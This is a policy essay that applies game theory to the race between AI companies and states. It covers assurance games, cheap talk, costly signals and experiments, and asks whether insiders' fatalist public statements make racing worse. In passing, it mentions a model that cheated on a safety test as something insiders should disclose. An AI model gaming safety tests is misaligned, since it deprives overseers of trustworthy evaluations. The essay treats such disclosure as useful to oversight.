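| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three, but public information can be safer than private information. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows every team's capability.

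This result is about rivals' capability and doesn't address their intentions, the subject of most fatalist talk. An insider who reveals that a rival is only weeks behind could make a leading company less careful, even without revealing anything about whether the rival would stop. An insider's claim that rivals won't stop would change nothing in this model, because its teams have no way to stop.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time and can wait before deploying it. In each period, they decide whether to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win but, until a state has fully mastered the technology, also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Because e is less than 1, each state would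 rather lose than see a disaster.

As in the earlier model, more enmity never makes the race safer, but a close race can be safer than a lopsided one. Stafford and colleagues found that if enmity is high and the lagging state has a fair chance of winning with its cruder technology, it gambles. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance more safely. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state has little chance of winning, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up.

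Safety research can also backfire. In one low-enmity example, both states use the most powerful version of the technology they have at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, they can settle on not using the technology until they have mastered it. A modest improvement in safety could therefore lead them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

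In this model, pessimism about a rival can lead a state to race in two ways. When incentives fall in a middle range, each state refrains from the riskier deployments if and only if it expects the other to refrain, which makes the race an assurance game. A state may also deploy early to stop a more reckless rival from causing a disaster. According to Marks, AI developers reason similarly, so doubts about a rival's care give them a reason to hurry in addition to the prize.

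### When holding back serves self-interest

The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when that is correct. In their model for RAND, an American research institute, one of two countries will build AGI first and get A, while the other gets a smaller amount, B. Each has an even chance of being first if both go at the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

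Accelerating against a slower rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c, and in an assurance game with a belief threshold of g/c if c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, then g is 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and an assurance game with a threshold of 2/3 when c is 3. Raising c to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/2.

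In the formula, doubts about control and doubts about rivals can push in opposite directions. If a government comes to think racing is more dangerous, its estimate of c rises, and it needs less confidence in its rival to hold back. Coming to think the rival will race lowers p, which favors racing. The same warning can raise c and lower p. Suppose a government puts c at 3 and p at 0.7, and so holds back. If a warning lowers p to 0.55 but leaves c unchanged, the government races. If the warning also raises c to 4, it still holds back.

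This only works if the government believes that racing makes AGI more dangerous, because c is the harm that acceleration adds. If an insider convinces a government that AGI is equally dangerous at any pace, the government has no new reason to slow down.

Abraham and colleagues considered chicken unrealistic because in their model it would require something odd, such as a benefit from dangerous AI. But this is partly because they assume that two racing countries create no more danger than one, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose that g is 2 and c is 1, and that a race between both countries lowers each country's payoff by a further 3, perhaps because it might lead to war. The game is then chicken, because each country would like to race alone but would rather give way than race against the other.

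Others also conclude that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game or stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post, applies the argument to companies as well as countries. If winning is worth W and losing control of the AI costs D, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China could be in both sides' interests.

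### The 2026 argument for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argue that self-interest alone could lead states to halt work on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a halt. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races. A state that races against a pausing rival becomes more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1. Losing control harms both states, and C is the size of that harm on the same scale.

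The outcome depends mainly on C. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

- C below about 1.6: racing is the only stable outcome.
- C between about 1.6 and 8.9: the states are in an assurance game.
- C above about 8.9: pausing is better whatever the rival does.

The confidence a state needs in its rival falls quickly across the middle range, from about 79% when C is 2 to 31% when C is 4 and 3% when C is 8. Fatalist claims about rivals could therefore matter a great deal to a government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, but hardly at all to one that thinks it would be eight times as bad. A state that is well ahead may pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway.

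These boundaries depend on debatable premises. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk were 5%, mutual restraint would be stable only if C exceeded about 2.9. The threshold doesn't change much because, in this model, less risky racing also gives less of a speed advantage.

A more serious problem is that in the model, one state still builds superintelligence even if both pause. It does so with complete safety, and each state has an even chance of being the builder, so mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each. In a real moratorium neither state would have superintelligence, and a government might value that outcome at less than 0.5. If the value were 0.3, with everything else the same, C would have to exceed about 3.2.

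Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show how leaders would weigh it against a chance of dominance. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, in capital letters, that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means this literally, he thinks the prize is enormous, which makes C small by comparison.

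### The case against racing, and the case for it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with four assumptions behind the view that a country should race:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing, or probably will.

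They represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma and then change its payoffs in three steps.

| Payoff to a country | Case for racing | Add the dangers of a race | Doubt that the winner dominates | Add the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers of a race include accidents with misaligned AI, misuse, nuclear instability and preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. A test showing that a system is dangerous has little value to a developer that can't stop. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability.

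These are strong reasons to want to avoid a race. But lowering the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 doesn't change a country's choice, since 1 is still better than the 0 it gets by holding back alone. After the next change, racing is still at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does. Only the last change makes restraint the better choice, and the threshold is then 1/3. So the conclusion depends mostly on the claim that cooperation would bring large benefits of its own, which supporters of racing are least likely to accept. The paper also warns against putting much weight on anything except the order of the payoffs, so the 1/3 is not a measurement.

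Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

Supporters of racing can accept that this is an assurance game and still race. Their strongest argument is about the risk to a country that wrongly trusts its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay has reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, argued that any government worried enough to want a treaty would also realize that being months behind could mean being behind permanently. Hunter Ash, whom the August post quotes, adds that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build weapons without using them. He thinks building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that held back would have no way to retaliate.

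If they are right, holding back alone is disastrous. Lowering the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −10 in the assurance game at the start of this section raises the confidence each side needs that the other will hold back from 2/3 to 12/13, or about 92%. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint, but governments are rarely that sure of what an adversary will do in secret.

The August post's reply is that losing the race, however bad, can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but a worse loss can make cooperation much harder, because each country needs more confidence that its rival won't race. Suppose the chance of losing control of the AI is 20%, and that losing control is nine times as bad as winning the race is good. To hold back, a country needs to be 44% confident that its rival won't race if losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and 62% confident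 if losing is three times as bad.

There are also positive arguments for speed. The benefits of AGI would come sooner, and researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to align them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable.

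The choice therefore depends heavily on whether losing would be permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that it would be. A country might need a lead of many steps to dominate a rival, and a rival with capable hackers could steal the leading model or sabotage the data center that runs it. The possibility of theft makes losing less final, which lowers the threshold, but it also means that a country that has stopped could have its own model used against it, as Christiano fears. The evidence for a permanent and decisive advantage looks too weak to justify racing whatever the risks. But a cautious government might not want to assume that no such advantage exists, so the threshold could be high even for leaders who take the dangers seriously.

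### Repeated play and verification

Real companies and governments choose more than once, so they can punish a rival that breaks a deal. Abraham and colleagues analyzed a strategy called grim trigger, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both race for good. This can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, but AGI would end the game, leaving no later rounds in which to punish a rival.

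Suppose again that g is 2 and c is 1. In every round before AGI arrives, each country also earns 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both race, 1.5 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Under the formula, restraint is then stable only if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below one half. If a round lasts a year, a government that comes to believe AGI will probably arrive within a year has no reason to keep the deal. Forecasts of imminent AGI could therefore weaken cooperation even if the forecaster never mentions rivals.

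The result also depends on mutual restraint earning more than mutual racing in the meantime. That may not hold for AI companies, whose revenue and investment depend on frequent improvements. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a single-round game between the United States and China that ends with each sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does allowing preemptive strikes. Cooperation can become possible once he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

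The value of verification, meaning ways to check what a rival is doing, depends on the game. In an assurance game it may be enough, because each side wants to hold back if it can be sure that the other will. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing by itself, since a country that knows its rival is holding back still does better by racing. The parties also need enforcement, such as sanctions large enough to make racing alone unattractive. In repeated play, each side needs verification to detect violations so that it can punish them.

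Large data centers are easier for inspectors to see than better algorithms, so any limit on AI would become harder to check as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Inspections might also reveal how capable each side is. The results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this could make a close race more dangerous, so it would be safer for an inspector to report only whether each side was complying.

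Some proposals require less trust. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leading state shares other technical discoveries in return. Under some conditions, neither has an incentive to break it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand disasters whatever the pace of the race. This would also reduce the harm from a wrong guess about China.

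### Which game companies and states are playing

Pachocki and the leading American companies have publicly asked for limits, but this doesn't show whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In either game, a company would want limits, because it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. If it were sure that its rivals had stopped, and no law obliged it to stop, it would stop in an assurance game but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

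With ordinary products, a company would probably keep racing even if its competitors waited, because releasing a better model would win customers at little risk to itself. This part of the competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma, so gloomy remarks about rivals should make little difference to it. Research on AI that improves itself is more likely to be an assurance game, in which each company prefers to slow down if it expects the others to do the same, at least for executives who believe their own estimates of the danger. Pachocki's wish for the whole field to go slower while OpenAI keeps up makes most sense in that game.

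Companies also have more rivals than the players in the two-player games. Suppose that a company has the 2/3 threshold from the first game, that one racing rival is enough to spoil everyone's restraint, and that it has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the threshold, so the company races. Small doubts about each rival can together lead a company to race, even when doubt about any one of them would not. However, companies are subject to a government that can fine or close those that cheat, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is the better choice.

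The United States and China have no such authority above them. They are also more hostile to each other, and each finds it harder to see what the other is doing. But there are only two leading powers, and a loss of control would harm both. If their leaders accepted the risk estimates that insiders have published, they would be in an assurance game under most of the models above, probably one with a high threshold. If the leaders think those estimates are exaggerated, they see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, and more pessimism about the other side does not change their choice.

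In late 2026, the two governments may not be equally committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although two of the three also wrote the case against racing, so their judgment is not independent. If they are right, American officials who treat a Chinese sprint as certain are setting p, the probability that China will hold back, too low. In an assurance game, that mistake could prevent an agreement that both countries would have preferred.

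## What a public statement can change among rivals

AI executives do not need an insider to tell them that speed pays. They deal with the same investors, customers and competitors every day. If a public statement changes what they do, it must add something they did not already know, and it can do so in three ways:

- It can reveal private information, such as a failed safety test or how soon a company expects to finish a new model.
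- It can reveal intentions, such as whether the speaker's company would hold back if others did.
- It can make a shared worry common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

The outcome of an assurance game can depend on common knowledge. Suppose the CEOs of companies A and B each privately favor a slowdown, and a go-between secretly shows each of them the other's memo saying so. A's CEO knows that B's CEO favors a slowdown, but doesn't know that B's CEO has read A's memo. A's CEO may therefore think that B will race because it still expects A to. If both CEOs announce their views on the same stage, each knows the other has heard, which removes this doubt.

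Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation. They thought it was especially important to avoid misunderstandings on this point between countries with different languages and cultures.

Fatalistic public statements can make distrust between rivals common knowledge. A company that privately doubts its rival may still hold back if it thinks the rival trusts it. The rival's trust becomes harder to believe in once employees of both companies have said publicly that nobody will stop.

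### Whether cheap talk can stop an arms race

Cheap talk is communication that carries no penalty for the speaker and binds no one. In a race, a company benefits if its rival holds back, whether or not the company plans to hold back too. Sincere companies and liars therefore both have reason to sound conciliatory, which makes cheap talk seem useless.

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) showed that cheap talk can sometimes help anyway. According to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, the paper started from Thomas Schelling's story of an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a gunfight, but each suspects the other might fire first.

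In the model, two governments decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. If only one builds, it gains μ and the other loses d, which is more than any government's cost of building. A government whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does. A government with a higher cost prefers that neither builds, but would build if it expected the other to.

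Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, μ is 0.05 and d is 1.2. Only 5% of governments would then build whatever the other did. But the 5% risk of facing one of them leads others with low costs to build, which raises the share to 11%. The higher risk leads more governments to build, and the share rises to 17%, 25%, 34% and eventually 100%. Both governments therefore build, even though each can be 95% sure that the other would prefer mutual restraint.

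Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens, however small μ is, whenever F(c) × d ≥ c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs of c or less. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the spiral can stop early.

They then let each government announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing whether to build. In the equilibrium they found, governments with the lowest costs of building and those with high costs say Dove, while those in between say Hawk. Two Hawks both refrain from building, and a Hawk and a Dove both build. When two Doves meet, those with high costs refrain and those with the lowest costs build.

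Each government has a reason to follow this odd code. Those with the lowest costs want the other side unarmed, so they pose as peaceful. Those with high costs want to avoid needless arms races. Those in the middle care most about matching the other side, and saying Hawk guarantees that they will know what the other side will do.

In the example, the formulas give a 43% chance that neither government builds, up from zero without talk. The chance is 63% if only 1% of governments would always build, and 85% if 0.1% would. Talk still makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

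This shows that words alone can help, but not that they usually will. Both sides must understand what the messages signal, and there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore each other. Conciliatory words also prove little about any one speaker, since in the 5% example about a quarter of the governments that say Dove are posing and will build even if the other side says Dove too. Baliga and Sjöström compare them to Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. When an AI company says it would welcome limits, its rivals likewise have to consider that it may be posing.

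### An insider as a third party

Most insiders don't decide whether their company races, so a model in which only decision makers speak does not fit them well. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) adds a third party who knows how willing one side's leader is to fight, and whose only possible action is to make a public statement. Everyone knows what this speaker wants. In the AI case, the speaker might be an employee, investor or adviser who knows how willing company A's board is to race, and company B hears the statement.

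Baliga and Sjöström found that the effect depends on the game:

- If racing is a strategic complement, as in an assurance game, only a speaker who wants company A to race can change anything.
- If racing is a strategic substitute, as in chicken, only a speaker who wants company A to hold back can change anything.

A speaker who wants company A to race and a speaker who wants peace both want company B to hold back, so either will say something that makes B more aggressive only if it also moves A in the direction they want. In an assurance game, alarming B also alarms A, which suits the speaker who wants A to race. The speaker who wants peace would always choose the most calming words, so B learns nothing from what that speaker says.

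A public statement can make both companies more likely to race. Suppose, for example, that each company's cost of racing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that a company gains 0.2 if it races alone, and that it loses 0.6 if it holds back alone. Without a third party, each company races with a probability of one third. A third party who wants A to race will speak out about 10% of the time, when A's board would otherwise hold back but could be frightened into racing. After the statement, A is certain to race, and B races with a probability of 60%.

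Even the speaker's silence makes things slightly worse, because B infers from it that A is not one of the waverers, who would have held back if left alone. B then races 35% of the time. Over all cases, the chance that both race rises from 11% to 18%, and the chance that neither does falls from 44% to 36%.

The companies can't agree to ignore the speaker, because the message contains real information about A. Each would also urge the other to stay calm, whatever it planned to do itself. A leader who doesn't respond to a provocation may look weak, which for a chief executive could mean losing investors.

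Swapping the 0.2 and 0.6 turns the game into chicken, and a speaker who wants restraint can be effective. A's chance of racing falls from 43% to 36%, but B's rises to 46%, because B now expects A to give way. A lone company whose staff visibly force it to slow down could embolden its rival in this way.

It isn't obvious which case applies to AI. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) presents a later model in which conflict between risk-averse players has strategic complements if fighting does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise. The first company to build a much stronger AI might gain a large advantage, but losing control of it would do a lot of damage.

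People like Coxon, who openly want restraint, may be able to affect an assurance game, although the 2012 model seems to imply that they can't. The speaker in the model knows only how willing A is to race, whereas AI insiders also know things about the danger, which affects both companies. If Coxon persuades a rival's board that racing is riskier than it thought, he changes the rival's payoffs, which are fixed in the model. Insiders also address voters and governments, which can impose limits on everyone.

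The model applies better to race justifications. Someone who wants a company to go faster, and who announces that its leaders are ready to race ahead of everyone, can frighten a rival into responding in a way that makes the announcement come true. Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs gain extra power when the other side can't distinguish their actions from those of a country's leaders. China may well have trouble making that distinction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. They consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

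### Why public statements get extra weight

A company that wants to match its rivals will pay more attention to a public statement than the statement deserves as evidence, because it knows that the others have heard it too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much more. In their model, each person tries to choose an action that suits the facts but is also close to what everyone else chooses. The share of attention that goes to the public signal is

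α / (α + β(1 − r))

Here α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of each person's private evidence, and r, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching others.

Suppose several companies are deciding how long to delay a risky model. One company's own tests suggest ten months, a well-known scientist says four, and the two sources are equally reliable. If the company cares only about the facts (r = 0), it gives each source half the weight and waits seven months. If matching others matters as much as the facts (r = 0.5), the company gives the scientist's statement two thirds of the weight and waits six.

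The company is being rational. Its own best estimate is seven months, but it knows that the other companies have heard the scientist and doesn't know what their tests found. Its best guess of their average estimate is therefore 5.5 months, and its guess of what they think others estimate is 4.75. Each further round of guessing brings the figure closer to four.

A mistake in a public statement does more harm for the same reason. Errors in private tests tend to cancel out across many companies, but everyone hears the same public error. If the scientist's figure is three months too low, the average delay will be two months too short. It would be one and a half months too short if no company cared about matching the others.

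A public statement probably has the most influence when it is about rivals' intentions, because a company has detailed evidence about its own models but knows little about what its competitors would do. If its private evidence about them is only a quarter as precise as the public statement, the statement gets 89% of the weight when r is 0.5. A confident remark that nobody will ever stop could therefore have more influence than the speaker's knowledge justifies. In games of strategic substitutes, people instead give extra weight to their private evidence.

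### What makes developers likely to cooperate

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too:

- High trust: each is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is valuable.
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
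- Shared downside: everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

Trust is the probability p from the earlier games, and the other four factors are payoffs that set the belief threshold. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the threshold was 2/3. Changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the threshold to 1/2. A company that is 60% confident that its rival will show restraint would then switch from racing to restraint without trusting the rival any more than before.

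Insiders' public statements affect rivals differently depending on the subject. Evidence that racing is dangerous shows rivals more clearly what they all stand to lose. A law that fines companies for skipping safety tests reduces the advantage of cheating, so campaigning for one can help even if everyone remains just as suspicious. Predicting that oversight will fail does little except lower rivals' trust in each other.

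Askell and colleagues also warned that trust can spiral in either direction, since a company that sees its rival trusting it less has reason to trust the rival less. They advised against needlessly adversarial rhetoric "lest it become self-fulfilling". For simplicity, their own paper treats companies as caring only about profit. They did not believe this, and noted that treating companies this way can also be self-fulfilling.

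OpenAI's summary of the paper suggests building trust by being open about spending on safety, publicly committing to high standards and working jointly on safety benchmarks, all of which give rivals something to check. The paper argues that such steps would help but doesn't test whether they do, and it came from a company with an interest in being trusted.

### Claims, warnings and costly commitments

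How much a statement should change a rival's beliefs depends on which companies would be likely to make it. If companies that intend to race are as likely to make it as companies that would hold back, a rival learns nothing from it about the company's intentions. The table below uses invented probabilities to show the effect on a rival that starts out 50% confident that the speaker's company would hold back.

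| What the company does | Chance if it would hold back | Chance if it would race | Rival's confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that nobody will stop, itself included | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Says it would slow down if others did | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Gives outside evaluators continuing access | 60% | 10% | 86% |

With a threshold of 2/3, only the costly step persuades the rival to hold back. The conditional statement is helpful but too easy to make. (If the company is silent where others have opened their doors, the rival's confidence falls to about 31%, so one company's commitment can put pressure on the rest.)

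An employee's statement is weaker evidence of a company's plans than the company's own, because the employee may not know what the board will do. The effect also depends on which company the statement is about. If someone at company A says that company B will never slow down, B's executives already know whether that is true. But they learn that people at A expect B to race, which makes A more likely to race. Governments and other companies, which know less about B, may become more pessimistic about either company slowing down.

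A conditional warning, such as "we will lose control unless inspectors can check every large training run", describes a danger, implies that the protection against it does not yet exist, and identifies the step for rivals to agree on. It may lower their confidence in one another for now while making an agreement more attractive.

Costly signals are statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, at least if they later break their word. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, divides them into four kinds, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied these to AI:

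- Tying hands: a public commitment, for example to test models, that would embarrass the company if it broke it.
- Sunk costs: money spent at the start, for example on testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price paid over time, for example for continued verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs: money spent up front that the company can later recover, for example on models whose workings are easier to interpret.

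A signal works best when sending it does little harm to an honest company but a lot to a dishonest one. Suppose a company gains 3 units from its rivals' trust, and it loses 1 unit by admitting evaluators if it follows its safety rules but 5 if it is hiding violations. Only the company that follows its rules will admit them. Anthropic's September 2026 commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, was a step of this kind. But a dishonest company loses much less if it can choose the evaluators or send them away.

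Promises also weaken as the stakes rise. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two problems:

- Power shift: a penalty that deters a country today may look trivial once AI has made it far stronger.
- Type shift: leaders change, and so do their aims, so a sincere promise may not last.

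Companies may be unable to reassure their rivals permanently, because reputational damage may not restrain a company that is weeks from an overwhelming lead, and a new chief executive may drop the last one's commitments. However, Patell and Guest point out that a partial increase in confidence can be enough to keep a rival from drastic action, and that it need only last until the strategic situation changes. In the earlier games, this means a commitment only has to move p past the threshold.

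### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

A warning is less convincing if the speaker would profit from making it whether or not it was true. AI executives face this suspicion because calling their product dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Dario Amodei, who had just published an essay calling for slower AI development. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock listing. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing practices it already has. He also says nobody can read the essay neutrally, because whether readers find it responsible depends on whether they already see Amodei as the good AI executive or as a huckster.

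A single warning can have opposite effects on two rivals. One that trusts the speaker may take it as an offer to cooperate, but one that doesn't may conclude that the leading company wants to freeze the race while it is ahead, and so trust it even less.

Karpf's evidence is more relevant to the rules companies propose than to whether AI is dangerous. A company can be right about the danger and still propose rules that favor itself, so it makes sense to examine the rules. Racing doesn't prove that a company is insincere either, since a worried company may race because it distrusts its rivals.

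Insiders are more believable when they say things that hurt them. Coxon gave up shares, which suggests that he was sincere, but not that he was correct. A company could show similar sincerity by supporting a rule that would delay its own next model. CSET adds that several signals sent at once can reinforce or contradict one another. When OpenAI's chief scientist asks the field to slow down while his company continues the research that speeds it up, rivals have to decide which signal to believe.

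### Whether insiders should stay silent

The models above give some support to the objection that insiders should perhaps keep their fears to themselves if pessimistic talk can make a race worse. Morris and Shin found that more precise public information can leave people worse off, because people rely on it too heavily. Morris and Shin also note that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile. An insider's guess about AI catastrophe is surely more prone to error than a trade statistic.

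Morris and Shin's formula supports silence only in unusual conditions. More precise public information does harm only if matching others matters more than the facts (r, the weight on matching, is above 0.5) and private evidence is more than 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)] times as precise as public evidence. That threshold is never lower than 8. A reply by the economist Lars Svensson, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, describes their result in its subtitle as favoring transparency. Companies' private evidence about each other's intentions isn't eight times as precise as the public evidence, and governments have very little private evidence about any company's models.

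The main reply is that people who oversee AI can't act on risks they don't know about. Askell and colleagues explain that customers can't judge the safety of a complex model for themselves, and that regulators who can't assess its risks may be too strict or too lax. They think communicating the risks is critical to getting enough people interested in cooperation. Rivals may also take a company's silence as a sign that nobody there is worried.

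Insiders could instead report privately to a regulator. This is often the right choice for details that would help hackers or criminals, and Askell and colleagues agree that developers should not publish everything. But in September 2026 no federal agency was required to check the most advanced models, so American insiders had no obvious official to tell. A private report also can't make a concern common knowledge among rivals.

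Insiders have the strongest case for speaking publicly about what they have seen themselves, such as a model that cheated on a safety test or a manager who skipped one. Overseers need this information. The case is much weaker for guesses about whether competitors would ever stop. Insiders often know little more about that than anyone else, and a public prediction that competitors won't stop is the kind of claim most likely to help make itself true.

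The prediction "Nobody will slow down" combines a fact about the speaker's employer with a guess about everyone else. A more careful version would be "My company won't slow down alone, but I think it would accept a limit that its main rivals also accepted and inspectors could check." A speaker who gives a probability of disaster can help by giving two, one for a continued race and one for a world with the limit in place. Rivals then learn how much the speaker thinks the limit would reduce the risk.

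Some insiders believe that no such limit is possible. They should not pretend otherwise, since false reassurance can also prevent people from acting, and rivals who discovered the pretense would trust the next warning less. But they can say how much of their belief comes from direct knowledge and what a rival or government would have to do to change their minds.

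## What experiments show about pessimism and cooperation

Experiments show how people act when they see or expect a rival racing, whereas game theory predicts what companies would do if they followed only their payoffs. None of the experiments below tested how AI executives act after hearing a fatalist claim, so each covers only part of how such a claim could affect the outcome.

### A laboratory AI race

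*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to the AI case. In the experiment, 338 online participants each played a company racing one competitor to develop a technology. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

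Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance: that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The first result is surprising because the incentives in the two versions were very different. For players who stuck to one choice throughout, both versions are assurance games, but playing Safe made sense at the 60% maximum only if a player was about 68% confident that the rival would play Safe too, compared with 3% at the 90% maximum. People played Unsafe equally often in both versions, which suggests that few of them were working out the odds.

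The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step of lead.

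Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control would hurt everyone. The players were also reacting to something they had seen a rival do, while a fatalist claim is only a prediction of what rivals will do.

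### Conditional cooperation

An older experiment, reported in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), measured how people respond to different levels of cooperation by others. The researchers put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. They could keep their tokens or put them into a shared project, which returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens but earned the group as a whole 1.6.

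Each student first chose a contribution, then filled in a table showing what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then selected one member of each group, whose table determined their contribution based on the average the other three had given. This gave everyone a reason to fill in the table honestly.

Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about ten tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fit none of these patterns.

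A player who cared only about money would have written zero in every row. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so pessimism about others should not affect such a player's choices, but it would have affected the choices of half of these students. The students played only once, so they were not protecting a reputation. The sample is small, but the design isolates the effect of beliefs on behavior unusually well.

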